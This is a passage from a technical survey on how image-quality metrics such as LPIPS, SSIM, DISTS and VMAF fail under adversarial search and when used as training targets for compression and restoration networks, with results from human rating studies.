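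*Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) argues that trying to refute a metric is much more efficient than trying to confirm it, since collections of rated images cover so few of the possible images. In theory, one counterexample is enough to refute it.

### Holding one metric fixed while moving another

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed a way to compare two metrics. A program searches for two pictures that one metric scores equally and the other scores as differently as possible, and people then compare the pictures. If people see that one is clearly better, the metric that scored them equally is wrong. The program then swaps the metrics' roles and searches again.

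Wang and Simoncelli introduce the idea with a gray square on a darker background and two formulas for perceived contrast. One formula takes the difference in luminance between square and background, and the other divides that difference by the background's luminance. On a screen that can show luminances from 10 to 180, the search might start from a background of 40 and a square of 60. If the difference stays at 20, the ratio can be as high as 2 (background 10, square 30) or as low as 0.125 (background 160, square 180). If the ratio stays at 0.5, the difference can be as large as 60 (background 120, square 180) or as small as 5 (background 10, square 15). Viewers then say which square in each pair stands out more. If they consistently pick the same square from the equal-difference pair but are close to guessing on the equal-ratio pair, the ratio formula is better.

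With a photograph, the program has to get to the extremes in small steps. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the fixed metric, which lists how much its score would change per unit of change in each pixel, and let $g_2$ be the gradient of the metric to be moved. The program steps in the direction

$$G = g_2 - \frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{g_1\cdot g_1}\,g_1$$

which is $g_2$ without the part that would alter the fixed score. In a two-pixel image with $g_1=(1,1)$ and $g_2=(3,1)$, this gives $G=(1,-1)$, so the program brightens one pixel and darkens the other. The fixed score changes by $1-1=0$ and the other rises by $3-1=2$. This is exact only for very small steps, so the program follows each one with a correction that returns the fixed metric to its starting value.

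In one demonstration comparing squared error with SSIM, Wang and Simoncelli added noise with a mean squared error of 1,024 to a photograph, then searched from there for pairs of pictures that one metric scored equally. In the pair with equal squared error, one picture looked very good and the other had lost many of the important structures. SSIM also failed, though less badly. Both pictures in the pair with equal SSIM had obvious artifacts, but in one the damage was concentrated in a few areas and looked worse overall.

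To measure how badly each metric failed, five people, one of them an author, compared 200 pairs of pictures twice each. The pairs were made from 10 photographs at 10 starting levels of noise, and the two pictures in each pair had either equal squared error or equal SSIM. At low noise, people were guessing on both kinds of pair. At medium and high noise, they picked the better picture much more reliably when the two had equal squared error than when they had equal SSIM. On the equal-SSIM pairs at high noise, the five people disagreed with each other. This may partly count in SSIM's favor, since a metric meant to predict average opinion should give similar scores to pictures that divide people evenly, but five people are too few to settle that.

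The search can get stuck before it reaches the most extreme pair, so failing to find a bad pair is little evidence that the metric is sound. Any bad pair it does find is still evidence against the metric. Both metrics in a competition can fail. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) ran LPIPS against LASI, a metric based on linear prediction, and each left a different kind of artifact, with smoother ones from LPIPS.

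The method also needs gradients, which some metrics don't have, and a lot of computation. *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2020) describes a group version that avoids both problems by choosing pairs from a pool of existing pictures. Each metric gets one score for how well it exposes the other metrics' mistakes and another for how well it resists having its own exposed. These pairs are less extreme than synthesized ones, but Ding and colleagues note that synthesized pairs can look so unnatural that they may have little practical importance.

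### Searching for the original

Ding and colleagues tested 17 full-reference metrics, using only one at a time. Their program starts from either pure noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of a photograph $x$, and changes the pixels to minimize the metric's distance $D(x,y)$ between the photograph and the altered image $y$. If the metric is suitable for optimization, the search should lead back to the original photograph.

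All the scores improved, but not every search recovered the original image. Searches using MS-SSIM, DISTS, PAMSE (a variant of squared error) and NLPD (which models early stages of human vision) did, though their speed could depend on the starting picture. Searches using many of the other metrics made the starting picture look worse, often with artifacts characteristic of the metric. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to many-to-one features, meaning that different images can produce the same feature values. Their examples include three neural-network metrics, GTI-CNN, DeepIQA and PieAPP.

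PieAPP does well on ordinary tests. On 980 enlarged photographs, its rank correlation with human opinion was 0.849, the highest of the 13 metrics that Ding and colleagues compared, while MS-SSIM's was 0.717. That is a good reason to choose PieAPP over MS-SSIM for ranking the output of existing programs, but the recovery test suggests that PieAPP is better avoided as a target for optimization.

A failure here may mean only that the search stopped at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score although a much better picture exists elsewhere. The metric doesn't necessarily give the bad picture a perfect score. The distinction makes little difference to someone who wants to optimize against the metric, because training can get stuck in the same way.

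The test is easy to pass. Squared error passes trivially, yet favors blur whenever a network can't reproduce the original exactly. Ding and colleagues used the test only for screening, then trained 44 networks and had people compare the results.

### Changes that a model predicts people won't notice

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, looked at small changes instead. For a given picture and a fixed total pixel change, they calculated which pattern of change alters a model's internal responses the most and which alters them the least. They called these patterns the most-noticeable and least-noticeable eigen-distortions. If the model resembles human vision, people should see the first at very low strength and the second only when it is strong.

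The calculation starts from the model's responses $f(x)$ to a picture $x$ and the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels:

$$J = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!T}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

This is the Fisher information matrix if the responses have equal, independent noise. The two patterns are its eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector's predicted detection threshold, the strength at which people begin to see the pattern reliably, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue.

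For example, suppose a model has two responses to a picture with two pixels, $x_1+x_2$ and $0.1(x_1-x_2)$. The eigenvalues are 2 for brightening both pixels together and 0.02 for brightening one while darkening the other. Their ratio is 100, so the model predicts that the second change must be ten times as large as the first for people to see it. If people see both changes equally well, the model has a blind spot for local contrast.

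Berardino and colleagues computed these patterns for six photographs and measured how strong each had to be for people to notice it. On each trial, a person saw the original and an altered copy for one second each and said which looked more distorted. From 120 trials per pattern at varying strengths, the researchers estimated each person's threshold, the strength at which that person was right 75% of the time. For a good model, the ratio of its least-noticeable pattern's threshold to its most-noticeable pattern's threshold should be large.

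They compared three models fitted to the human ratings in TID2008. One was an ordinary four-layer neural network with 436,908 parameters. Another reused VGG16, a network trained to recognize objects, with 13 fitted weights for combining its layers. The third, called On-Off, had 12 parameters and imitated the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between the eye and the visual cortex. On held-out images from TID2008, the three models' predictions had correlations of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82 with human ratings, respectively.

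The eigen-distortions clearly separated the models and reversed the order that the correlations suggested for On-Off. Its patterns matched human sensitivity much better than those of either neural network. A simplified version of On-Off, with a correlation of only 0.74, also beat both networks. All the successful models included local gain control, which divides each response by a measure of nearby brightness or contrast, as neurons in the early visual system do. Most people would read 0.86 against 0.74 on a standard collection as a decisive win, but the difference was a poor guide to which model would hold up on changes chosen to expose its weaknesses.

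Some versions of LPIPS use features from VGG16. That network's early layers predicted human sensitivity moderately well, slightly better than the four-layer network fitted to ratings. Deeper layers did worse, and the deeper the layer, the more easily people saw the patterns it barely responded to. This may be because a network trained to name objects learns to ignore changes that don't affect the name, even obvious ones.

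The test used only six photographs, and the method covers only slight changes to a given picture. The method also uses only the two extreme patterns, so, as *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) notes, it can't distinguish two models whose extremes are similar, even if they differ everywhere in between.

### Misleading LPIPS in both directions

In the first of two attacks on LPIPS, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, looked for pictures that are very different to people but close according to LPIPS. They moved the pixels of one photograph toward those of an unrelated photograph, while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original no greater than that of a slightly noisy copy. Over 30 photographs, using the VGG version of LPIPS, the altered pictures ended up 16.2 times as far from the originals in pixel distance as the noisy copies, and they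 looked very different from the originals.

The opposite attack maximized the LPIPS distance while keeping the pixel change small. The altered pictures looked nearly the same as the originals, but the average LPIPS distance between an original and its altered version was 3.12 times the average distance between two different photographs in the dataset.

Kettunen and colleagues' repair, E-LPIPS, applies the same random transformation $T$ to both pictures before comparing them, and averages over many such transformations:

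$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\left[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\right]$$

Each transformation can shift the pictures by up to 7 pixels, flip them, swap their color channels, darken the channels by different amounts and shrink the result by a factor of up to 8. A pattern that exploits one feature at one exact position may stop working when the picture shifts by three pixels, so an attacker has to find a change that works under nearly all the versions. E-LPIPS also uses more of the network's layers, randomly drops 1% of the features, and averages neighboring values instead of keeping only the largest.

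These changes cut the distance from 16.2 to 3.0, even though the attack used full knowledge of the random transformations. The extra layers and the averaging operation lowered it only to 14.5. Adding shifts and flips brought it to 10.8, then color changes to 6.3, shrinking to 4.6 and randomly dropping features to 3.0. In the opposite attack, the distance fell from 3.12 to 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs.

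E-LPIPS agreed with human choices on BAPPS about as often as ordinary LPIPS did. It scored 69.2%, compared with 68.7% and 70.1% for two ordinary versions of LPIPS and an average of 73.9% for people. A developer who looked only at these scores would have had no reason to prefer E-LPIPS.

The eigenvalue analysis from the previous experiment helps explain why LPIPS is so easy to mislead. Near any photograph, its distance is approximately a quadratic function of the pixel change. Kettunen and colleagues estimated that this function's largest eigenvalue is about 112 million times the smallest for LPIPS, but only about 25,600 times for a simplified E-LPIPS. Taking square roots, a change in LPIPS's least sensitive direction can be over 10,000 times as large as one in its most sensitive direction and still produce the same score, compared with 160 times for E-LPIPS. Human vision is also more sensitive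 to some changes than others, so a ratio of 1, which squared error has, isn't the goal. But it is hard to believe that human sensitivity varies by a factor of 10,000.

### Retraining metrics on altered pictures

Another defense is adversarial training, in which the metric is trained on pictures that a program has altered to mislead it. *R-LPIPS* (2023) retrains LPIPS's feature weights this way and leaves the underlying network unchanged. The resulting metric has no guarantee of resisting attacks other than those tried. *LipSim* (2023) presents a metric with a provable limit on how much a small pixel change can move its score. On NIGHT, a collection of human similarity judgments, LipSim's agreement with people fell from 85.6% to 75.3% when an attack could alter each pixel by up to 3% of the full range, while R-LPIPS's fell from 70.6% to 32.5%. The comparison somewhat favors LipSim, because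 its developers had tuned it on NIGHT, while R-LPIPS was trained on a different dataset, BAPPS.

The most recent figures come from *BiRQA* (2026), in which Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova tested LPIPS, TOPIQ (a leading metric) and their own new metric on KADID-10k, a collection of 10,125 rated pictures. An attacker with full access to each metric was allowed to change every pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255 to improve the score. The table gives rank correlations with human opinion before and after the attack. The one-step attack moves every pixel once in whichever direction improves the score, while C&W is stronger and searches over many steps.

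| Metric | Training | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Ordinary | 0.893 | 0.542 | 0.260 |
| LPIPS | Anchored | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.578 |
| TOPIQ | Ordinary | 0.938 | 0.524 | 0.284 |
| TOPIQ | Anchored | 0.911 | 0.847 | 0.584 |
| BiRQA | Ordinary | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.295 |
| BiRQA | Anchored | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.610 |

The correlation collapses because the attack raises some pictures' scores far more than others, so bad pictures end up ranked above good ones. Raising every score by the same amount would leave the ranking and the correlation unchanged.

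"Anchored" refers to Gushchin and colleagues' version of adversarial training. Half the pictures in each training batch stay unaltered and serve as anchors. The training penalizes the metric whenever an altered picture scores above an anchor that people rated slightly better, or below one that they rated slightly worse. If the scores of the anchors are within $\varepsilon$ of the human ratings, each altered picture has anchors within $\eta$ of it on both sides, and no picture crosses an anchor by more than $R\delta$, where $R$ is the range of ratings in the batch and $\delta$ the largest penalty, then no score in the batch is off by more than

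$$E \le \varepsilon+\eta+R\delta$$

With ratings from 0 to 10, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\eta=0.25$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 0.45 points. This limit applies to the training batch, so it does not guarantee anything about a new picture or a stronger attack. The method also assumes that the alterations are too slight to change what people think of the picture. The method clearly helps, but the retrained metrics still lose about a third of their correlation under the C&W attack.

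### Metrics that see only the altered picture

A no-reference metric receives only the image or video being scored, which doesn't show whether a pattern was in the original scene. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) tests 15 such metrics with nine attacks. Six of the attacks compute a separate change for each picture, including the maximum differentiation method with squared error held fixed. The other three each prepare one pattern in advance and add it to every picture.

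Antsiferova and colleagues raised the scores of all 15 metrics by altering pictures. They rescaled the metrics so that ordinary pictures score between 0 and 1. The smallest average gains were 0.10 for MANIQA and 0.17 for NIMA. The largest was 2.59 for FPR, which estimates the missing original's features from the damaged picture. FPR's gain is more than twice the range of ordinary scores, so no real improvement in the pictures could account for it. The more resistant metrics tended to crop or resize the picture before scoring it, which may disrupt finely tuned patterns for the same reason that E-LPIPS's shifts do.

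Averaging over attacks can hide large differences between them, though. MANIQA ranked first mostly because of the single-pattern attacks, which on average lowered its score. Against a common attack that adjusts each picture over many steps, it was the fourth most vulnerable of the 15 metrics, while CLIP-IQA, whose average gain was middling, held up best. An optimizer that follows a metric's gradient resembles the many-step attack more closely than the single-pattern ones, so the overall ranking isn't a good guide to which of these metrics would make the safest training target.

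The benchmark also had no human viewers. Antsiferova and colleagues estimated visible damage with SSIM, PSNR and squared error, so people might have preferred some of the altered pictures with smaller score gains. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024) later collected more than 60,000 human votes for a benchmark of 30 defenses and 14 attacks on nine no-reference metrics. MSU, the Moscow university behind the original benchmark, has extended it to more than 40 metrics, including full-reference ones.

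Full-reference metrics are also vulnerable. Antsiferova and colleagues recount that Ghildyal and Liu attacked six of them in 2023 and found that the more accurate learned metrics were less robust than traditional ones. Ghildyal and Liu also designed changes to distort LPIPS scores by shifting pixels slightly instead of altering their values, and these changes distorted other metrics' scores too. Checking one metric against a second may therefore not catch its errors.

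Newer work tries to build robustness into the metric. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) is about network designs that withstand such alterations. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds on a version of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, that has been made robust to them. *FS-IQA* (2025) smooths a metric's features to certify a limit on how much an alteration can change its score. Gushchin and colleagues consider certified defenses still too slow for real-time use.

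### From one picture to a trained system

A search over pixels can prove that a metric has a blind spot, but it is far less constrained than most real systems. It can set every pixel separately and run for any length of time on one picture. A codec can produce only the pictures that its format and bit budget allow, and a restoration network has to handle every input with the same weights. If misleading a metric takes a different, finely tuned pattern for each photograph, a network may never learn to produce those patterns, although they would raise its score.

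The single-pattern attacks suggest that some faults are easier to exploit than others. A system could probably raise its FPR scores by learning one faint pattern and adding it to every output, since FPR's scores rose sharply under such attacks. This probably wouldn't work against MANIQA, whose faults seem to require a new pattern for each picture.

Kettunen and colleagues' own training runs are a reason not to read too much into the attacks. They trained networks to remove noise and enlarge photographs, using either LPIPS or E-LPIPS as the target. E-LPIPS had been about five times as hard to mislead in the pixel search, yet the networks trained on it were on average only slightly better, though consistently so. With some network designs, training on LPIPS occasionally produced strange results, which never happened with E-LPIPS. But most of the time, the networks trained on LPIPS avoided its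 worst blind spots, which a program working on single pictures had found easily.

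## Compression and restoration networks trained on a metric, then rated by people

Kettunen and colleagues compared two closely related metrics in their training runs. Ding and colleagues compared 11 full-reference metrics on four tasks. They trained a separate network for each combination, 44 in all, and asked people which network's pictures looked better.

### Forty-four networks

The four tasks were removing heavy noise from a photograph, undoing motion blur, enlarging a photograph fourfold in each direction, and compressing one to at most 0.25 bits per pixel. The simplest of the eleven metrics was mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the pixel errors. Seven others were MS-SSIM, VIF, GMSD, VSI, NLPD, LPIPS and DISTS. The last three were CW-SSIM, a form of SSIM that tolerates small shifts and rotations; FSIM, which compares edges and other low-level features; and MAD ("most apparent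 distortion"), which combines one model of vision for barely visible damage with another for obvious damage. This MAD is unrelated to Wang and Simoncelli's MAD competition.

Within each task, all 11 networks had the same design and initial training on MAE. Each then continued training on its own metric, so differences between the final pictures come almost entirely from the metrics, though FSIM and VSI needed gentler training settings because their scores otherwise had trouble converging. The initial MAE training also provides a baseline that a better metric should improve on.

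A network may produce ugly pictures because the metric is flawed or because training failed. To check the training, Ding and colleagues tested whether the network trained on each metric got a better average score on that metric than the other ten networks did, using photographs outside the training set. This held for 43 of the 44 networks. The exception was the deblurring network trained on MAE, which came second on MAE and produced pictures much like those of the NLPD network. The check doesn't prove that training found the best possible network. But if people dislike the pictures from a network that passed, those pictures still score better on the metric, on average, than those of ten other networks, some of which people like better. More training on the same metric is unlikely to correct this mismatch.

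The human test compared 55 pairs of networks per task on each of 20 photographs, for a total of 4,400 pairs across all tasks. The 25 raters were aged 18 to 22 and knew something about image processing. They saw two networks' results on either side of the original, could zoom in and take as long as they liked, and chose the better one. At least five people judged each pair, so each metric was involved in at least 1,000 choices per task. Ding and colleagues turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use for reward models.

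### Which pictures people preferred

Training with MS-SSIM or MAE gave the best results for removing noise, while DISTS and LPIPS were best for the other three tasks. The difference between DISTS and LPIPS was statistically significant only for enlargement, where DISTS did better.

Ding and colleagues attribute this to differences between the tasks. Denoising requires separating noise from the picture, and both MAE and MS-SSIM favor smooth results. The other tasks require a network to fill in information missing from the input, and LPIPS and DISTS are sensitive to fine texture. That sensitivity can hurt denoising. The LPIPS and DISTS networks sometimes left noise in smooth areas, probably because it resembles plausible texture.

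Most surprisingly, MS-SSIM had no significant advantage over MAE on any of the four tasks. MS-SSIM predicts the ratings in standard image collections far better than MAE does, and it had become a standard "perceptual" training target. With only 20 photographs, the test could have missed a small advantage, but probably not one as large as expected from those collections. Many of the other metrics did worse than MAE.

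A metric's results on the standard collections would have been a poor guide to choosing a training target. On the color pictures of TID2013, VSI has the highest published rank correlation with opinion scores (0.897) of the ten metrics that Ding and colleagues list, and LPIPS has the second lowest (0.670). Yet LPIPS was one of the two best targets in three of the four tasks, while training on VSI caused severe ringing.

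Ding and colleagues also tested how well each metric predicted people's choices between the networks' pictures, using the BAPPS scoring rule, under which random guessing scores 0.5. On the deblurring pairs, FSIM scored 0.490, VSI 0.470 and GMSD 0.454, all slightly worse than guessing. LPIPS and DISTS scored about 0.79. Part of the reason for the low scores is that 10 of the 55 pairings included a picture from the network trained on the metric being tested. If that network has learned to exploit the metric, the metric will tend to get those pairs wrong.

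### What went wrong in the pictures

Ding and colleagues traced most of the faults to the metrics' designs. They don't sort the faults into blind spots and wrongly rewarded changes, and some of the labels in the last column are debatable.

| Trained on | Visible fault | Cause given by Ding and colleagues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, MS-SSIM, NLPD | Blur | Under uncertainty, something like an average of the possible originals scores best | Wrongly rewarded change |
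| FSIM, VSI, GMSD | Ringing | Heavy reliance on edge strength, with too little weight on brightness and local phase | Wrongly rewarded change |
| VIF | Excessive contrast | The formula normalizes using statistics of the original only | Wrongly rewarded change |
| MAD | White dots | Its statistics miss much of the structure of natural images | Blind spot |
| GMSD | Dark pictures | It discards local brightness | Blind spot |
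| NLPD | Color shifts, such as a red cast | A grayscale metric, applied to each color channel separately | Blind spot |

A metric wrongly rewards blur only when the network is uncertain about the original. MAE differs slightly from squared error because the best guess under MAE is the median of the possible values rather than the mean. Suppose a thin dark hair crosses a pale background, and the hair covers each pixel in only a third of the possible originals. The mean gives a faint gray smear, while the median leaves the hair out.

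Ringing is easier to understand with numbers. Suppose the original has an edge strength of 20 at some pixel in a patch of grass, and a blurry restoration has a strength of 5. Leaving out the small constant in GMSD's formula, the local similarity is

$$\frac{2\cdot 20\cdot 5}{20^2+5^2}\approx 0.47$$

If the network adds ripples with a strength of 20, the similarity rises to 1. The ripples don't have to match the grass in direction or brightness, because the formula contains only the strength. Ding and colleagues describe such solutions as shortcuts that networks can exploit.

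The white dots are harder to classify. According to Ding and colleagues, MAD cannot detect any damage that preserves the statistics it measures. That explains why the dots don't worsen the score, but not why they appear. The main structures were sharp in the pictures deblurred by the network trained on MAD, so the dots may be a side effect of changes that improve the score. The compression network trained on CW-SSIM covered its pictures with a repeating pattern, which remains unexplained.

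Some of these faults do not occur in the traditional datasets of rated images. Ding and colleagues point out that which faults appear also depends on the network's design, its initialization and the training method. Another team training on MAD might therefore get something other than white dots.

### When the codec pays for its bits

A codec has to balance quality against file size. Ding and colleagues simplified this by leaving the bit count out of the training objective, because finding a fair balance for each of 11 differently scaled metrics would have taken too long. Their compression network shrinks a picture by a factor of 16 in each direction and stores 64 one-bit values at each remaining position, which limits it to $64/16^2=0.25$ bits per pixel.

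Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023), in *Perceptual impact of the loss function on deep-learning image coding performance*, consider this a serious flaw and repeated the compression test with the bits included. They trained a popular learned codec to minimize

$$\text{Loss} = \lambda D + R$$

where $R$ is the number of bits, $D$ is the metric's distance from the original and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. For each metric they adjusted $\lambda$ until the codec used about 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 bits per pixel. They tested nine metrics: squared error, SSIM, MS-SSIM, FSIM, GMSD, LPIPS, DISTS, NLPD and VSI. VIF and CW-SSIM dropped out after early trials, because they gave poor pictures or unstable training.

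Mohammadi and Ascenso had 120 online workers compare versions of six photographs. To save time, the researchers borrowed the Swiss system from chess tournaments. Each worker compared neighbors in a ranked list and swapped them where necessary until the order stopped changing. The researchers then counted each picture as preferred to everything below it in the final list, so many of the "votes" are inferred rather than taken from direct comparisons. If the workers had no preference, each of the nine metrics would get 11% of the votes.

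DISTS and MS-SSIM did best overall, and squared error was often a close second. At 0.4 bits per pixel, MS-SSIM did best on five of the six photographs. DISTS did best on the sixth, a picture of a woman, at all three bitrates. At 0.7 bits per pixel, DISTS was the best overall, although MS-SSIM and squared error beat it on a racing car and a domed church.

The codec trained on MS-SSIM failed badly on a photograph of a person with a ponytail at the lowest bitrate. It gave the face unnatural skin colors, viewers noticed, and its share of the votes fell to 8%, barely ahead of the SSIM and FSIM codecs. At the same bitrate, it produced the sharpest picture of the domed church and won the vote. A developer who tested only on buildings could easily have missed the problem with skin. The codecs trained on NLPD and GMSD also had shifted colors and low contrast, which agrees with what Ding and colleagues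 saw.

The two studies agree on DISTS but not on MS-SSIM or LPIPS. Ding and colleagues found LPIPS among the best targets for compression, but Mohammadi and Ascenso found that it produced ringing and much worse results than MS-SSIM on the photograph of the church. Including the number of bits may explain the disagreement, but the studies also used different networks, photographs and raters. Six photographs are also very few when the best metric changes from one photograph to the next.

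*ProxIQA* (2019) shows the color problem more clearly, along with a partial remedy. It compared a codec trained on SSIM alone with the same codec trained on squared error. At equal SSIM, the SSIM codec needed 29% fewer bits. At equal PSNR, averaged over brightness and two color channels, it needed 134% more. It preserved fine detail well but lost color accuracy. Adding squared error to the training objective reduced the saving at equal SSIM only to 22%, while the penalty at equal PSNR fell to 15%. PSNR predicts perceived quality poorly, but it responds to every pixel in every channel, so it limits how far the color can drift.

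### Autoencoders trained on LPIPS

Both compression studies used autoencoders, networks whose first half turns a picture into a short code and whose second half rebuilds the picture from it. Many image generators also work on such codes instead of pixels, so faults in the autoencoder can show up in every picture the generator makes.

An autoencoder trained on LPIPS produces texture where one trained on pixel error would produce blur. In Ding and colleagues' compressed picture of an airplane, the LPIPS and DISTS networks replaced the lost grass with grass that looked similar. Training on LPIPS typically causes false texture and, at low bitrates, ringing. In *Perceptually Optimizing Deep Image Compression*, Chen, Bampis and colleagues (2020) call losses based on the same kind of object-recognition features "notorious for creating unpleasant artifacts".

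Developers often add an adversarial loss to suppress such patterns. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the autoencoder's outputs from real photographs, and the autoencoder's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its output as real. LPIPS compares one output with one original, so a faint pattern that barely changes the features adds little to the loss each time it appears. But if the pattern appears in most outputs and in hardly any real photographs, the discriminator can learn to recognize it. The discriminator also keeps learning during training, so its blind spots don't stay fixed for the autoencoder to exploit.

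However, a discriminator is a bad judge of individual pictures. Ding and colleagues found that its estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.366 with opinion scores on LIVE. It also doesn't compare the output with the original, so developers combine it with a full-reference metric. Ding and colleagues did this with an existing deblurring network, DeblurGAN-v2, by replacing its squared-error and feature losses with DISTS and keeping a small adversarial term. The two examples they show have sharper edges and stronger contrast. The average DISTS distance fell from 0.22 to 0.18, but a drop is expected after training on DISTS, and they collected no human ratings of this network.

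### A small network in front of JPEG

Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) showed in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics* that even a tiny network with fixed weights can learn to mislead a metric on picture after picture. The pixel searches in the previous section had left this open. Their network has 32,707 weights and alters a photograph just before JPEG compresses it. The metric compares the compressed result with the untouched photograph, and training adjusts the network to improve the score. JPEG's rounding blocks the gradients that training needs, so they trained with a smooth approximation of JPEG.

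Each of four networks was trained on a different metric: LPIPS, DISTS, VIF or HaarPSI, which compares simple wavelet patterns. The scores improved by up to 36.8% for LPIPS, 34.5% for DISTS, 98.0% for VIF and 22.6% for HaarPSI. At one low quality setting, the LPIPS network improved the score on 97.8% of 1,500 test photographs, and the VIF network improved it on all of them. With real JPEG, the average gains were smaller, for example 18.9% for LPIPS and 20.4% for VIF.

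Siniukov and colleagues then showed 531 people pairs of compressed pictures, one with the alteration and one without. The table gives the share of cases in which people preferred the altered picture.

| Metric | Ahead according to the metric | Ahead according to people |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |

The metrics wrongly rewarded these changes, and almost nobody liked the result for VIF. The exact figures are uncertain because people saw only "several" pairs, and because the paper's Bradley–Terry scores, as labeled, favor the altered pictures by two to one for every metric. The percentages and the paper's conclusions both contradict those scores, so the labels are probably reversed.

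LPIPS does badly here but did well as a training target for Ding and colleagues, probably because their networks had more to fix. A deblurring or enlarging network starts with a badly damaged picture, and most of the ways to improve its LPIPS score are real repairs. Siniukov and colleagues' network starts with an undamaged photograph. It can still help by preparing the picture for JPEG, but it has less room for real improvement, so more of the gain comes from exploiting the metric.

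A second metric can sometimes reveal that a score has been artificially raised. PSNR and SSIM were the best detectors, since their scores tended to fall when another metric's score was raised this way. DISTS did not detect the alterations aimed at LPIPS, possibly because the two metrics have similar structures. PSNR and SSIM can detect this kind of manipulation even though they would be a poor choice for ranking unmanipulated codecs by appearance.

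### Training on an imitation of the metric

VMAF's formula is too complicated to supply usable gradients, so Chen and colleagues trained a small proxy network to predict a picture's VMAF score from the picture and its original. The proxy is differentiable, so a learned codec can train on its output. Training data for the proxy is easy to make, because a computer can calculate the true VMAF score of any picture without human ratings.

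The proxy failed badly when it was trained first on a large collection of damaged pictures, then frozen while the codec was trained to maximize its score. The proxy's scores quickly approached 100, while the true VMAF scores stayed much lower. For one picture, the proxy predicted 97.74 when the true score was 5.35. The proxy had been trained on familiar damage such as JPEG compression and blur, but the codec began producing kinds of damage absent from its training data, and the proxy's predictions for these were meaningless.

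The repair is to train both networks in alternation. Each round has three steps:

1. With the proxy frozen, the codec's weights change to improve the proxy's score.
2. The true VMAF formula scores the codec's latest pictures.
3. The proxy's weights change to bring its predictions closer to those true scores.

If the codec finds a picture that the proxy overrates, that picture becomes a training example for the proxy, and the codec loses the advantage. The proxy's scores and the metric's agreed closely from early in training. Chen and colleagues also kept a squared-error term in the codec's objective to steady training, because the proxy keeps changing.

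This keeps the proxy's scores close to VMAF's, but it doesn't make VMAF agree with people. *ProxIQA*, an earlier paper by the same team, tested that agreement separately. The researchers compressed 10 photographs at four bitrates with two versions of the same codec, one trained on the VMAF proxy and one on squared error. Then 41 volunteers compared all 28 pairs of versions for each photograph. For the same quality as judged by the volunteers, the VMAF-trained codec needed 17.7% fewer bits on average, with savings between 9% and 32.3%. Measured by VMAF, the average saving was about 23% on the full set of 24 photographs. The two averages don't cover exactly the same photographs, but roughly three-quarters of the gain measured by VMAF seems to have been real.

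That is a much better outcome than preprocessing for JPEG, for several possible reasons. Training penalized every bit the codec used, the squared-error term kept its output close to the original, and the baseline, a codec trained on squared error alone, left a lot of blur to remove. A later, more sophisticated codec saved 28.7% according to VMAF, but Chen and colleagues report no viewer study of its pictures.

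Reward models imitate human judgment in the same way that the proxy imitates VMAF. But keeping them up to date is much harder, because their developers have to ask people for new judgments, whereas the proxy can be given the correct VMAF score for every new picture in a fraction of a second.

### Metrics on neural codecs

Some researchers doubt that existing metrics work at all on neural codecs, because the damage looks so different. In *Full Reference Video Quality Assessment for Machine Learning-Based Video Codecs*, Majeedi, Naderi and colleagues (2023) found that metrics designed for traditional codecs did not closely match people's opinions of machine-learned ones. They tested the metrics on 30 videos compressed by contest entrants and two traditional codecs. *When Metrics Mislead*, a trade report from Streaming Learning Center, gives scores for how well each metric ranked whole codecs.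 Uncertainty in the ratings limits even a perfect metric to 0.975. PSNR scored 0.82, a retrained VMAF 0.90 and the researchers' own new metric 0.93. The retrained VMAF therefore came close to a metric built for the purpose, while PSNR fell well short.

The trade report's other main source is *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2025), a study of JPEG AI, a new image compression standard based on neural networks, at high quality settings where damage is hard to see. The researchers compressed five photographs at ten bitrates each and collected 96,200 responses from 459 people. In most trials, they made the damage easier to see by enlarging the picture, doubling the errors and flickering between the copy and the original.

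Several metrics ranked the JPEG AI pictures very well. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.963 for VMAF's no-enhancement-gain version, 0.918 for MS-SSIM and 0.899 for ordinary VMAF. Yet most of the 15 metrics overrated JPEG AI relative to traditional codecs. Both can be true because a metric that gives every JPEG AI picture five undeserved points doesn't change their order, so the correlation within JPEG AI stays the same. But that metric will score JPEG AI higher than a traditional codec that people like equally well.

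*Evaluating Video Quality Metrics for Neural and Traditional Codecs using 4K/UHD-1 Videos* (Herb, Ramachandra Rao and colleagues, 2025) found that metrics were not significantly less accurate for neural video codecs than for traditional ones. The study compared two traditional codecs, AV1 and VVC, with two neural ones, DCVC-FM and DCVC-RT, using 216 clips and 30 raters. VMAF's Pearson correlation with opinion scores was 0.90 and 0.88 for the traditional codecs and 0.89 and 0.88 for the neural ones. LPIPS was the weakest full-reference metric, at 0.65 overall. The clips ranged from low-resolution video with obvious damage to nearly perfect 4K, which makes them easier to rank than clips of similar quality.

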